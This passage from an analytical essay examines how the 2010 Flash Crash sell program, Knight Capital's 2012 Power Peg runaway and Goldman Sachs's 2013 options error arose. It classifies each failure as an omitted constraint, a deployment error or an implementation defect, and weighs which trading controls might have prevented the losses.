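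The official figures show that high trading volume had become a sign of disappearing liquidity. In the worst fifteen seconds, 27,000 contracts made up 49 percent of trading, so about 55,000 changed hands in total. The $58 million of waiting buy orders covered only about 1,100 contracts at a price of 1,056. The 9 percent rule called for selling at least 5,000 contracts over the next minute, more than four times what those orders could absorb.

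In a simplified version of the official account, Zigrand and colleagues instead attribute the loop to "a lack of common sense in the coding". Bostrom's reading seems to fit the evidence better, because the code apparently did what it was designed to do and the user could have chosen an algorithm that took price into account. Zigrand and colleagues are right, however, that the loop needed two kinds of program, the seller's and the high-frequency traders', so testing the sell algorithm alone would not have revealed it.

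The fault can be described as a failed assumption that volume measures liquidity, or as a missing price limit, and each description suggests a different repair. A better measure of liquidity, such as the quantity of orders waiting in the book, could replace volume, but it might also fail because traders can cancel those orders in an instant. A price limit doesn't depend on measuring liquidity, because it stops the program once the price has fallen too far, whatever the reason.

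The trading programs were not especially sophisticated, and Bostrom calls the threat they posed fundamentally different from that of superintelligence. He also credits automation with helping to end the crash, since the exchange's automatic pause came faster than any person could have acted.

### Whether the fund left out a limit it would have wanted

Nothing in the official account suggests that the installed program differed from the approved one, that anyone typed a wrong number, or that the code contained a bug. The case for calling this an omitted constraint therefore depends on whether the fund group would have endorsed a limit beforehand. The staff interviewed market participants (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*), but their report does not explain why the fund group chose this algorithm. Waddell & Reed's statement that it intended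 no disruption doesn't settle the question either, since a firm can deliberately leave out a limit without wanting a crash.

The best evidence for an omission is the group's earlier behaviour. The CFTC and SEC staff found only two single-day sales of this size or larger in the E-Mini during the previous year, and the same group had made one of them. It made that sale by combining manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, a rate of fewer than 250 a minute, compared with an average of about 3,900 on 6 May. Hindsight can't have shaped this evidence, because the sale came before the crash. The group also had money at stake, since each index point off its average selling price cost it $3.75 million.

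But a hedger who expects a much deeper fall may sensibly accept any price, because a price limit can leave the hedge unfinished. One later stalled a hedge at Citigroup. The group may also have wanted to sell quickly that day. Even at the volume prevailing at 2:32, its 9 percent setting implied a sale in under an hour, more than five times as fast as the earlier sale. ITG's later figures for scheduled orders suggest that leaving out a price limit was not unusual.

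These arguments count more against a price limit than against a limit on pace. A cap of 1,500 contracts a minute would have let the group sell slightly faster than its own setting implied at the start. The group might still have refused the cap, because some sellers welcome a surge in volume as a chance to finish early, but fear of an unfinished hedge would not have been a good reason. The 2010 sale was therefore probably a case of an omitted constraint on pace. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the same is true of price. Even the conclusion about pace holds only if a slower sale would have prevented much of the harm.

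Most of the exchange's safeguards had no effect on the program. CME Group limited single orders to 2,000 contracts and to prices no more than 12 points below the last trade, but these limits did not block a sale made in small pieces. The market-wide halts required a 10 percent fall, and the Dow fell only about 9 percent. Only the stop logic was triggered, and it paused trading for five seconds without canceling the sale, which then resumed.

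People can also stop a selling program if they have time. In the crash of October 1987, many institutions used programs that sold futures as prices fell, a strategy called portfolio insurance. Zigrand and colleagues cite an estimate that these institutions had meant to sell almost three times as much as they managed to. By the afternoon of 20 October, many had apparently switched their programs off. The 2010 sale left much less time to step in, because it finished in 19 minutes.

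The SEC approved an automatic control in June 2010, before the staff had finished their final report. As Rooney explains, it required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. The rule would have halted trading in Accenture long before its price reached one cent, but it applied to shares, not to the futures that the algorithm sold.

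## Did the missing price limit cause the Flash Crash?

The 2010 sale counts as an example of an omitted constraint only if a price limit would have prevented the harm, so it matters how much the order contributed to the crash. People often confuse three claims about its role. The order was sufficient if selling 75,000 contracts in that way would have crashed the market even on an ordinary afternoon. It was necessary if prices would not have crashed that day without it, which lawyers call a "but-for" cause. Or it may only have deepened a fall that would have happened anyway. Chilton roughly held that the order was necessary but not sufficient, writing that there was "no one culprit" but that the markets "went into shock" when the program began to sell.

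### How much the program sold as prices fell

CME Group (2010) replied to the staff's findings on 1 October, calling the sale a legitimate hedge and arguing, in effect, that the sale was too small to blame. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of volume while the program ran. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

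Judging by the official figures, the program may also have sold less than its target of 9 percent of trading volume. High-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, which was over 33 percent of total volume. Total volume in those three minutes was therefore at most about 424,000 contracts, and 9 percent of that is about 38,000. The program sold only about 35,000 contracts in the whole 13 minutes to 2:45.

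But 424,000 is an upper limit and probably far too high. CME's volume figures imply that about 454,000 contracts traded in all 13 minutes. That would leave 30,000 for the other nine minutes, about a fifth of the pace at 2:30. The staff may have counted each fast trader's purchases and sales separately. If so, the market traded about 212,000 contracts in those four minutes, and the program's target was about 19,000, which it could easily have met.

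The program's target lagged trading volume by one minute, which would also have lowered its share as trading sped up. Volume would have had to grow by 80 percent a minute, or nearly eightfold in three and a half minutes, for this lag alone to cut the share from 9 to 5 percent. Trading did speed up greatly just before the low, so the lag may explain much of the shortfall, though perhaps not all of it.

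A small share of volume doesn't show that the seller had little effect. Much of the volume was fast traders reselling to one another, whereas the program only sold, and somebody had to end up holding every contract it sold.

CME's point about the rally is stronger. The program sold its last 40,000 contracts during the rally in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as it had sold during the fall. If selling at that pace were enough to cause a crash, prices could not have recovered. The fund group's earlier, slower sale hadn't crashed the market either.

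Kyle and Obizhaeva list the 2010 sale among several crashes that came with large, identifiable sales. In January 2008, for example, the bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of index futures that its rogue trader Jérôme Kerviel had bought. The list shows that large sales often accompany crashes, but because it includes only crashes, it can't show how often large sales happen without one.

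### Who bought the contracts

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the other side of these trades. It uses the exchange's record of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official findings drew on an early version of their analysis, so the paper is not an independent check on those findings.

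They classed an account as an intermediary if, from 3 to 5 May, it bought and sold throughout the day while keeping its net position very small compared with the amount it traded. They called the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers together never held more than 1,500.

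Between 2:32 and the low, accounts that were mainly sellers that day sold about 34,000 more contracts than accounts that were mainly buyers bought. Traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic bought most of the difference. They could hold more because many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

That gap of 34,000 is almost exactly what the program had sold by then. Subtracting its sales leaves long-term buyers and sellers roughly balanced. This seems to me the best numerical evidence that the order was necessary for the crash, but it is crude because it assumes that everybody else would have traded the same way without the program. Some of the buyers and sellers presumably came in only because the price had dropped.

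### The case against the high-frequency traders

The market data firm Nanex blamed high-frequency traders instead. Nanex had received raw data on the sale, according to ai-CIO's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*. The firm says in Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* that the seller's trades did "not occur near the ignition point". Melin's *Official Flash Crash Report Questioned In New Study* describes later work by Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, who found that the seller was much more passive, and the high-frequency traders more active, than people had thought.

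Nanex's strongest claim was that the program used only passive sell orders, which wait in the book until a buyer accepts their price. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained data from Waddell & Reed, counted half of the sell orders as market orders. The other half were limit orders, which also trade at once if their price is low enough.

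So the program was not purely passive, but it may have been passive much of the time. That would help to explain CME's figure of less than 5 percent, since few people buy from an order waiting above a falling price. But it would not rule out the program as a cause of the crash. In Beason and Wahal's data, waiting orders moved quotes about half as much as immediate ones, and whoever buys from a waiting order can still resell the contract a second later.

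Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash. For every second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with price changes in that second and the twenty before it. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell, while market makers did the reverse. During the fall on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' pattern hardly did. For the high-frequency traders, only the link with the price change four seconds earlier differed significantly.

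But fast traders can do harm without changing how they trade. On the earlier days, they made 55 percent of the immediate sales just before the best bid dropped, compared with 34 percent of immediate sales in general. Selling slightly ahead of a price drop matters little when there are plenty of buyers at lower prices, but on 6 May there weren't. This fits the official account that fast traders amplified the fall, and makes it harder to argue that they started it.

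### The broken link between futures and shares

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, the economists Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation for the depth of the crash. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller of futures with buyers of shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link broke, leaving the seller dependent on the buyers who remained in a single market. They call their evidence "suggestive". According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, part of it is that the stocks whose prices first diverged between venues were also the first to crash.

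Menkveld and Yueshen put the break at about 2:44:27, more than three minutes after the steep fall began and a minute before the low. The break therefore can't have started the crash, but it may help to explain the final drop of 1.7 percent in fifteen seconds.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, find that SPY orders stopped reacting to E-Mini prices slightly later than Menkveld and Yueshen do. They used every recorded change in the E-Mini order book, to the millisecond, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen sampled it every 25 milliseconds. Until the exchange paused trading at 2:45:28, orders for SPY on Nasdaq reacted to E-Mini prices after the usual 7 or 8 milliseconds. For roughly the next ten minutes, they found no reaction. The widest price gaps also came after the low, when SPY traded above the futures for about three minutes, at times by five index points or more. Aldrich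 and colleagues suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits by buying so many futures on the way down.

They also found a fault in the public record of SPY trades. From 2:42:45, some off-exchange trades appeared late, but they weren't marked as late until the delay reached 90 seconds at 2:46:18. To anyone watching, the price would have seemed to flicker between two levels. On 6 May, SPY's highest and lowest prices were more than 50 cents apart in 878 quarter-second intervals. This happened at most once on any other day in their sample. They leave open whether the confusion frightened market makers away or was just a by-product of frantic trading. Either way, it began after futures prices had started to fall steeply.

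### What was wrong before 2:32

Other researchers look for causes before the program started. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, point to one-sided order flow, which they call "toxic" because a market maker who keeps buying from sellers tends to lose money as the price falls. They calculate their measure, VPIN, by dividing trading into blocks of equal volume and averaging the imbalance between buying and selling across them. A block of 10,000 contracts, with 7,000 initiated by sellers and 3,000 by buyers, has an imbalance of 0.4. They found that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash, and thought the crash might not have happened if market makers had stayed in the market.

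Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, disputed this. They found that VPIN predicted short-run volatility poorly and reached its record after the crash, not before. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Rejoinder*, replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate. VPIN could have risen before the crash and peaked after it. The dispute has limited bearing on the cause, because waiting buy orders had already fallen by more than half since the morning and nobody seriously doubts that the market was fragile.

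In April 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with "spoofing", which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. CFTC (2015) alleged that this conduct "contributed to the market conditions" behind the crash. According to the civil complaint, as quoted by the law firm Hagens Berman, Sarao's orders on the day of the crash came to between $170 million and over $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book for two hours. At the prices of the time, that is more than 3,000 contracts.

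The criminal complaint, which appears in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, alleges only that Sarao "contributed to" an imbalance between sell and buy orders, which was one cause of the crash among others. Sarao later admitted the civil allegations. According to the CFTC's 2016 summary, the resulting order found that he had successfully manipulated the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May. There was no Flash Crash on the other days, so the spoofing was not enough to cause one by itself.

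Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao's sell orders were necessary for the crash. Using data from 34 trading days, they estimated how the E-Mini price moved in the five seconds after 2,400 extra sell contracts appeared where Sarao usually placed them, a few price steps above the best offer. They estimated that the price fell by 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with a fall of about 500 basis points before the low in the crash. When they excluded 6 May, the day of the crash, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

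An average like this could miss a lot, because orders that sit in a thin order book for two hours may have more effect than the same orders would in five ordinary seconds. Aldrich and colleagues also concede that some programs may have left the market because the book was lopsided. The evidence that Sarao manipulated the market is strong, but the evidence that his orders explain the crash is much weaker.

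### Crashes with and without the order

Aldrich and colleagues built a simple artificial market to compare what happens with and without the large sale. Ordinary traders buy, sell and post orders at random. Two high-frequency traders join in after the price moves two steps in the same direction. After a fall, they sell to everyone at the best bid and then quote one step lower, which can set off another round. A run lasts about 17 minutes and counts as a crash if the price moves more than 5 percent within a minute, in either direction. To represent the large sale, the researchers raised the chance that an ordinary trader sells rather than buys from 50 to 54 percent, and tilted new waiting orders towards selling by the same amount.

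| Chance that an ordinary trader acts next | Runs that crashed without the large sale | Runs that crashed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

Aldrich and colleagues take these results as support for the official account, in which a large sale in a nervous market caused the crash. The sale does make crashes more likely in almost every case in the table. But in this model it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a crash, because 98 percent of runs with the sale have no crash when ordinary traders are active, and some runs crash without it when those traders are scarce.

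I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. A market that crashes in half of all 17-minute periods is unlike a real one, and we can't tell which row resembles 6 May. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so some of the differences may be chance. The simulated seller also keeps up the same selling pressure throughout, so we can't use the model to test a price limit or the effect of rising volume on the real program.

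On 9 August 2011, markets were about as tense as on 6 May 2010, and message traffic at CME was the heaviest it had ever been. Between 2:15 and 3:15 that afternoon, the E-Mini followed much the same path as on 6 May, but without the plunge and rebound. Tension and heavy traffic were evidently not enough to cause a crash. But the order book was also less lopsided than on 6 May, so the lack of a large seller may not be why there was no crash.

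### What a limit could have prevented

On balance, the order was not enough by itself to cause the crash, but a crash that deep probably would not have happened at that moment without it, and it almost certainly made the fall worse. This does not settle whether the missing price limit caused the crash, because a crash might still have happened if the order had included a limit.

A price limit of 1,100 would have held back up to 15,000 contracts between about 2:42 and the low. Even with all 15,000 held back, the gap between long-term sellers and buyers would have been 19,000 contracts instead of 34,000, still more than three times what high-frequency traders and market makers together ever held. But the limit would have removed those contracts from the worst few minutes, when fast traders were reselling everything they bought and arbitrageurs may have been running out of capacity. The fall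 would probably have been shallower, but I know of no evidence that the limit would have prevented it.

A cap of 1,500 contracts a minute would have allowed 19,500 contracts in 13 minutes, so by the time the market reached its low, it would have held back about as many as the price limit. Unlike the price limit, it would have worked from the start. By 2:42, the program would have sold at most 15,000 contracts instead of about 20,000. That difference of about 5,000 is larger than the 3,300 contracts that high-frequency traders had accumulated before they began to sell. If any single limit could have prevented the crash, a limit on pace is a better candidate than a limit on price, but this calculation doesn't prove that it would have worked, either.

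The fund's own loss is easier to trace to the missing price limit. If the fund sold those 15,000 contracts evenly between 1,100 and the low of 1,056, it received 1,078 on average, which is 22 points below the limit, for a total loss of $16.5 million. The E-Mini was back at its earlier level by 2:55 according to Aldrich and colleagues, or nearly back by 3:08 according to the official account. If the fund had waited half an hour, it could have sold the same contracts for 1,100 or more, although it could not have known that at 2:42.

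## Knight Capital, Goldman Sachs and errors of deployment

The program that sold futures in May 2010 had no limit on price or pace, but it did have a limit on quantity and stopped after 75,000 contracts. On 1 August 2012, a program at the broker Knight Capital kept trading long after it had filled customers' orders. It was also designed with a quantity limit, but Knight's developers had accidentally disabled it seven years earlier. Nobody had noticed because the firm no longer used the program, and it ran the program that morning by mistake.

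Knight, based in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The main public source on the failure is the SEC's order of October 2013, whose account starts in 2003.

### A function left on the servers

The program was part of SMARS, Knight's order router, which alone carried about 1 percent of trading in listed US shares. SMARS received parent orders from Knight's other systems and split them into child orders for exchanges and other venues. One function that did this was called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded by Power Peg's child orders, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order.

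Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, developers wanted the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's code. This left Power Peg without a working counter, so it would treat every order as unfilled and keep trading. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, presumably because nobody expected to run it again.

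The old code did no harm for another seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange prepared to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a trial scheme for orders from individual investors, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part, and planned to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched on Power Peg. On an updated server, setting the flag to "yes" would select the new function instead.

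Reusing the flag made it essential to update every server, because setting it to "yes" still activated Power Peg on any server with the old code. If the developers had created a new flag, a server without the update would probably not have run Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Releasing software in stages is usually a good precaution because a fault can show up on a few machines before it reaches the rest. Here it had little chance of exposing the problem, because live orders probably didn't carry the flag before the exchange's scheme opened on 1 August.

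### The morning of 1 August

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. When SMARS processed customers' orders for pre-market trading, another Knight system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees had received 97 of these e-mails by 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

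The SEC thought a procedure for monitoring these e-mails could have prevented the incident, but that may be optimistic. Anyone who had joined the firm since 2003 might never have heard of Power Peg, and those who remembered it would have expected it to be disabled. To catch the problem, a reader would have had to question why Power Peg appeared in the router's e-mails.

After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's systems recorded the parent orders as filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

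In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million executions, or about 19,000 per customer order. It traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, which is about 100 shares per execution and nearly 1.9 million per customer order. The SEC's press release (2013) refers to more than 4 million orders, not executions. The two counts can differ because one order can trade in several pieces and another may not trade at all.

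When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74, which meant it did not own those shares and would have to buy them later. It had not arranged to borrow any of them, although the rules on short selling require this.

Knight bought many shares at prices that its own buying had raised, and sold others at prices that its own selling had lowered. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

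Knight lost over $460 million, about 7 percent of the value of the unwanted positions. This averages about $10 million per minute of trading, although the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions. A group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, and it later merged with Getco, another trading firm.

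### How the rollback spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempted fix, the team restored the previous version of the software on the seven servers that had been working correctly. The flag now switched on Power Peg on those servers as well, and further parent orders began to activate it there.

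The rollback restored the old code on the other servers while customers kept sending the new kind of order. That combination had caused the trouble, and until then only the eighth server had been running it. Undoing the latest change is normally sensible because the previous version was working the day before, but in this case the exchange's scheme had opened since then. It would have been safer to stop accepting orders for the scheme or to disconnect SMARS from the market. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

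A rollback like this could do a lot of damage, because Power Peg never finished an order and each new one added to those already running. Suppose eight flagged orders arrived every minute, spread evenly across the servers. Before the rollback, one order a minute would go to Power Peg, and afterwards all eight would. If the technicians rolled back after 30 minutes, Power Peg would be working on 30 orders at that point and 150 orders 15 minutes later. Without the rollback, it would be working on 45 orders by then.

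How much Knight's rollback added to the loss is unknown. The SEC does not say when it happened, and the figures in its order are hard to reconcile. The SEC attributes the 4 million executions to 212 parent orders, and says elsewhere that Knight received those orders before the market opened. But it also finds that the rollback caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate Power Peg. Some of the 212 may have reached the router later than the rest, or the 4 million may not include the trades that followed the rollback.

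The rollback counts as a second deployment error, though a less obvious one because the technicians removed the code deliberately. They clearly did not expect the old version to send endless orders, so they had not approved what it did.

### The lost stopping condition

The trigger at Knight was a deployment error, not an omitted constraint, because the harm would not have happened if the system had been running as approved. The approved system had the new code on all eight servers and no Power Peg. Investigators can usually only guess how an approved system would have behaved, but seven of Knight's servers were running the approved software that same morning, with the same kind of orders, and they worked. The eighth server was running different software.

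But missing one server would not by itself have cost Knight $460 million. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would have filled each order in an outdated way and then stopped, and a few customers might have missed the benefits of the exchange's scheme.

| New code on the eighth server | Power Peg's counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | Working | The new function fills each order and stops |
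| Installed | Disabled | The same, because Power Peg is no longer there |
| Missing | Working | Power Peg fills each order and stops |
| Missing | Disabled | Power Peg fills each order and keeps trading |

Only the last combination is dangerous, and Knight had it. In its press release, the SEC therefore named "two critical technology missteps": the 2005 move of the counter and the faulty 2012 installation.

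Power Peg's designers had included the limit, but a later change to the code broke it. The lost counter is therefore an implementation defect, although a program that keeps buying without a limit looks like a case of a missing constraint.

The broken counter in Power Peg seems to count as a defect, because Knight's last design for Power Peg still required it to stop when the order was full. The 2005 change that broke the counter was part of approved work on a live router. It was meant to give another application a counter, and the SEC found that Knight had "inadvertently disabled" the one in Power Peg. One can reasonably object that the term applies to approved code, and that by 2012 Knight planned to delete Power Peg and did not approve of it in any form, with or without a counter. The definition does fit retired code less well than code in use, because nobody is responsible any longer for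 what retired code should do.

Knight had not given the router as a whole a rule against trading more shares than its customers had ordered. Every broker would have endorsed such a rule, so one could also call it the omitted constraint. The lack of this backstop helps explain why nothing stopped the orders, but the approved router had worked properly without it, so its absence does not explain why they started.

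The label matters mainly because each kind of fault needs a different fix. If Knight had treated the incident as an omitted constraint, it would have searched its designs for missing limits and found none missing from Power Peg's. To prevent the deployment error, it needed to check each server's software against the approved version. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event. To prevent the implementation defect, Knight needed to retest Power Peg after moving the counter, or to delete it in 2003. Any one of these steps would probably have prevented the incident.

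The choice of label also affects counts of incidents by type. Knight's failure can accurately be classed as a deployment error if incidents are sorted by trigger, or as a software defect if they are sorted by what made the loss so large.

### The controls that Knight lacked

The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to check by hand. The SEC found gaps in almost every control that might have stopped it.

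| Control | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Check on outgoing orders | Checks in the systems that fed orders to SMARS | A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| Price cap | A cap 9.5% beyond the best bid or offer | Cover for orders received before the opening, including the 212 |
| Position limit | $2 million for the account that collected the excess trades | A link to order entry |
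| Firm-wide capital threshold | Position limits for some trading groups | A threshold for the whole firm that stopped orders automatically |
| Monitoring | A screen showing positions after each trade | Automatic alerts, and a display of the limits themselves |
| Release procedure | Written procedures in other groups | A written procedure for SMARS |
| Incident procedure | None | Guidance on when to disconnect a system |

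The most direct remedy would have been for the router, SMARS, to compare the shares it traded with the shares ordered. If the 212 orders were for 500 shares each, they totaled 106,000 shares. Stopping SMARS at that total would have prevented almost all of the 397 million shares of trading, even if no one knew that Power Peg existed.

The price cap would have been much less useful, even if it had covered the 212 orders. It had no effect until a stock moved by 9.5 percent, and many of the stocks Knight traded moved less than that.

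The $2 million position limit seems the most frustrating gap. It applied to Knight's 33 Account, which held trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order and so received the shares Knight had bought or sold by mistake. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that pace the account passed its limit in under a second. If an automatic control had stopped the router after a full minute, Knight would have had about $150 million of unwanted positions and, at the same 7 percent loss, would have lost about $10 million.

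Senior employees noticed large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but they could not quickly work out where these came from because the account also held positions from other sources. The monitoring screen lagged during heavy trading, which made its figures inaccurate, and it did not show the account's limit.

Knight knew how to build such controls. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm's review of its controls, which began before the Market Access Rule took effect in July 2011, should have found that the router had nothing similar. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, said in the agency's press release that brokers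 must ask what would happen if each component of each system malfunctioned.

The rule is about controls on market access, but the SEC also found that Knight had broken it by lacking procedures for the "orderly deployment of new code". WilmerHale noted that some of the findings resembled Regulation SCI, a separate set of SEC rules on developing, testing and maintaining software, which was only a proposal at the time. The order is unusually useful for classifying the incident because it documents both the faulty release and the missing safeguards.

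### The test data of October 2011

Knight had an earlier, smaller runaway incident in October 2011. It used test data one weekend to practise recovering from a disaster, and when trading began on Monday morning, its Lead Market Making desk was still using that data to produce automatic quotes, the prices at which it offered to buy and sell. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

This is better classed as a deployment error than an input error, though it is a close call. The mistake was leaving the system in its test arrangement when live trading began, so it ran in a different environment from the approved one. It could also count as an input error because the quoting system was working from wrong values, but the test data were right for the test.

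Afterwards, Knight limited the quoting system to market hours, set it to stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. Stopping after a trade would limit the loss from any bad quote, whatever the cause, but this safeguard covered only that one system.

The SEC faulted Knight for responding to this and other incidents with changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". It thought the firm should have considered whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever their cause.

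Knight did not need to foresee the Power Peg failure to see that it lacked a general control against erroneous orders. The Market Access Rule, parts of which had by then been in force for three months, already required brokers to block them. Still, a firm that loses money because of leftover test data will naturally look at how it handles test data, and nothing about the incident pointed to a retired function in the order router.

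Knight's managers seem to have believed that the firm complied with the rule. In March 2012, eight senior employees signed statements for the chief executive, who then signed the required annual certificate. Because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

### Goldman Sachs's one-dollar orders

A year after Knight's failure, Goldman Sachs accidentally sent a large number of orders to the US options market. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Each contract in this case covered 100 shares, but traders quote the price per share, so a contract quoted at $1 costs $100.

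SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the SEC's order of June 2015, describes how the system was supposed to work. Goldman kept a stock of "axes", which were indications that it might buy or sell a given option if the price, size and other conditions were right. A matching engine compared the axes with customers' orders, and when two matched, Goldman sent the pair to an exchange. An axe without a matching order was supposed to stay in the engine.

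On 19 August 2013, Goldman switched to a new system that it had not configured properly, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). The next morning, before regular trading began, a configuration error turned the waiting axes into live orders and priced them all at $1, according to the SEC's settlement announcement (2015). Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the exchanges in less than an hour. They were for options on shares and funds with ticker symbols beginning with the letters I to K, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

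Goldman noticed the problem before the market opened, stopped creating the orders and began to cancel those it had sent, but it did not finish in time. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, covering 150 million shares. Because each contract covers 100 shares, a seller who accepts $1 per share for an option worth $5 loses $400 per contract. Goldman's potential loss was $500 million, or about $333 per contract.

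The design had kept the axes away from the exchanges, so this was not an omitted constraint. As at Knight, the system in operation had lost a limit that its designers had included. Deployment error is the most likely label, but the evidence is weaker than for Knight. The SEC refers to a "software configuration error" and The Star to a programming error, and the SEC's announcement leaves open whether anyone had reviewed the faulty settings. If engineers had written the mistake into the settings file and colleagues had approved it without noticing, the incident would be closer to an implementation defect. The SEC found that Goldman's written policies on software changes lacked several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident.

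### Blocks that an employee could lift

Goldman had two safeguards that Knight lacked at its router. The first was a price check on outgoing options orders, but Goldman set it far more loosely before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that price limits like the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders. They might not have caught all 16,000, because $1 is a reasonable price for an option worth $1.10.

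The second backstop worked. Automatic circuit breakers cut off outgoing options orders several times that morning, whenever the rate of messages passed a set level. But these were soft blocks, meaning that staff could override them. SEC Actions reports that an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored Goldman's trading systems, kept lifting them before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards.

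According to The Star, the employee believed he had the authority to lift the circuit breakers, and nobody objected. That does not explain why he thought the orders were genuine, but two of the SEC's findings may help. ThinkAdvisor reports that Goldman had switched on the new system without notifying Mission Control, so he may not have known that there was an untested source of orders. Goldman had also not properly circulated its policy on the circuit breakers to the employees who dealt with them.

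A circuit breaker that measures only the rate of messages can trip on a busy morning as well as on a faulty router, so somebody has to decide whether to let the orders through. The options traders could have decided better than Mission Control, because they would have known they had not meant to sell anything at $1. The Mission Control employee who lifted the blocks did not ask them. Requiring a trader's consent would have made the blocks harder to lift by mistake, but it would also have delayed genuine orders.

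Goldman had no effective capital threshold behind these controls. It calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and could not stop orders automatically when it passed the threshold. For several months, it had also left some business units out of the calculation. The SEC treated this as a separate failure that did not contribute to the incident. Still, the gap resembles the one at Knight, and it remained a year after Knight's losses had shown brokers the risk.

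The bank's first response included putting four senior technology specialists on leave, according to a Financial Times report cited in Fox Business' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions*. By the time of the settlement, everyone directly involved had left or gone on leave, an anonymous source told ThinkAdvisor. Goldman also said that it had strengthened its controls. This mattered more than the staff changes, because the next employee in Mission Control would otherwise have worked with the same blocks and the same unclear policy.

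Goldman lost about $38 million instead of $500 million because the options exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on obvious errors. The two options exchanges run by NYSE Euronext cancelled about 80 percent of the erroneous contracts, according to a source quoted by Fox Business. *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013), by the brokerage Themis Trading, points out that Knight's trades had to stand. One likely reason is that an option sold at $1 can be an obvious error, while many of Knight's trades were within a few percent of the normal price.

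If all of Goldman's trades had stood, its loss would have been larger than Knight's. A firm's loss is therefore a poor measure of how serious its fault was, because the loss depends partly on which trades the exchanges agree to cancel.

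## Mistaken entries and missing blocks at Citigroup, 2018 to 2022

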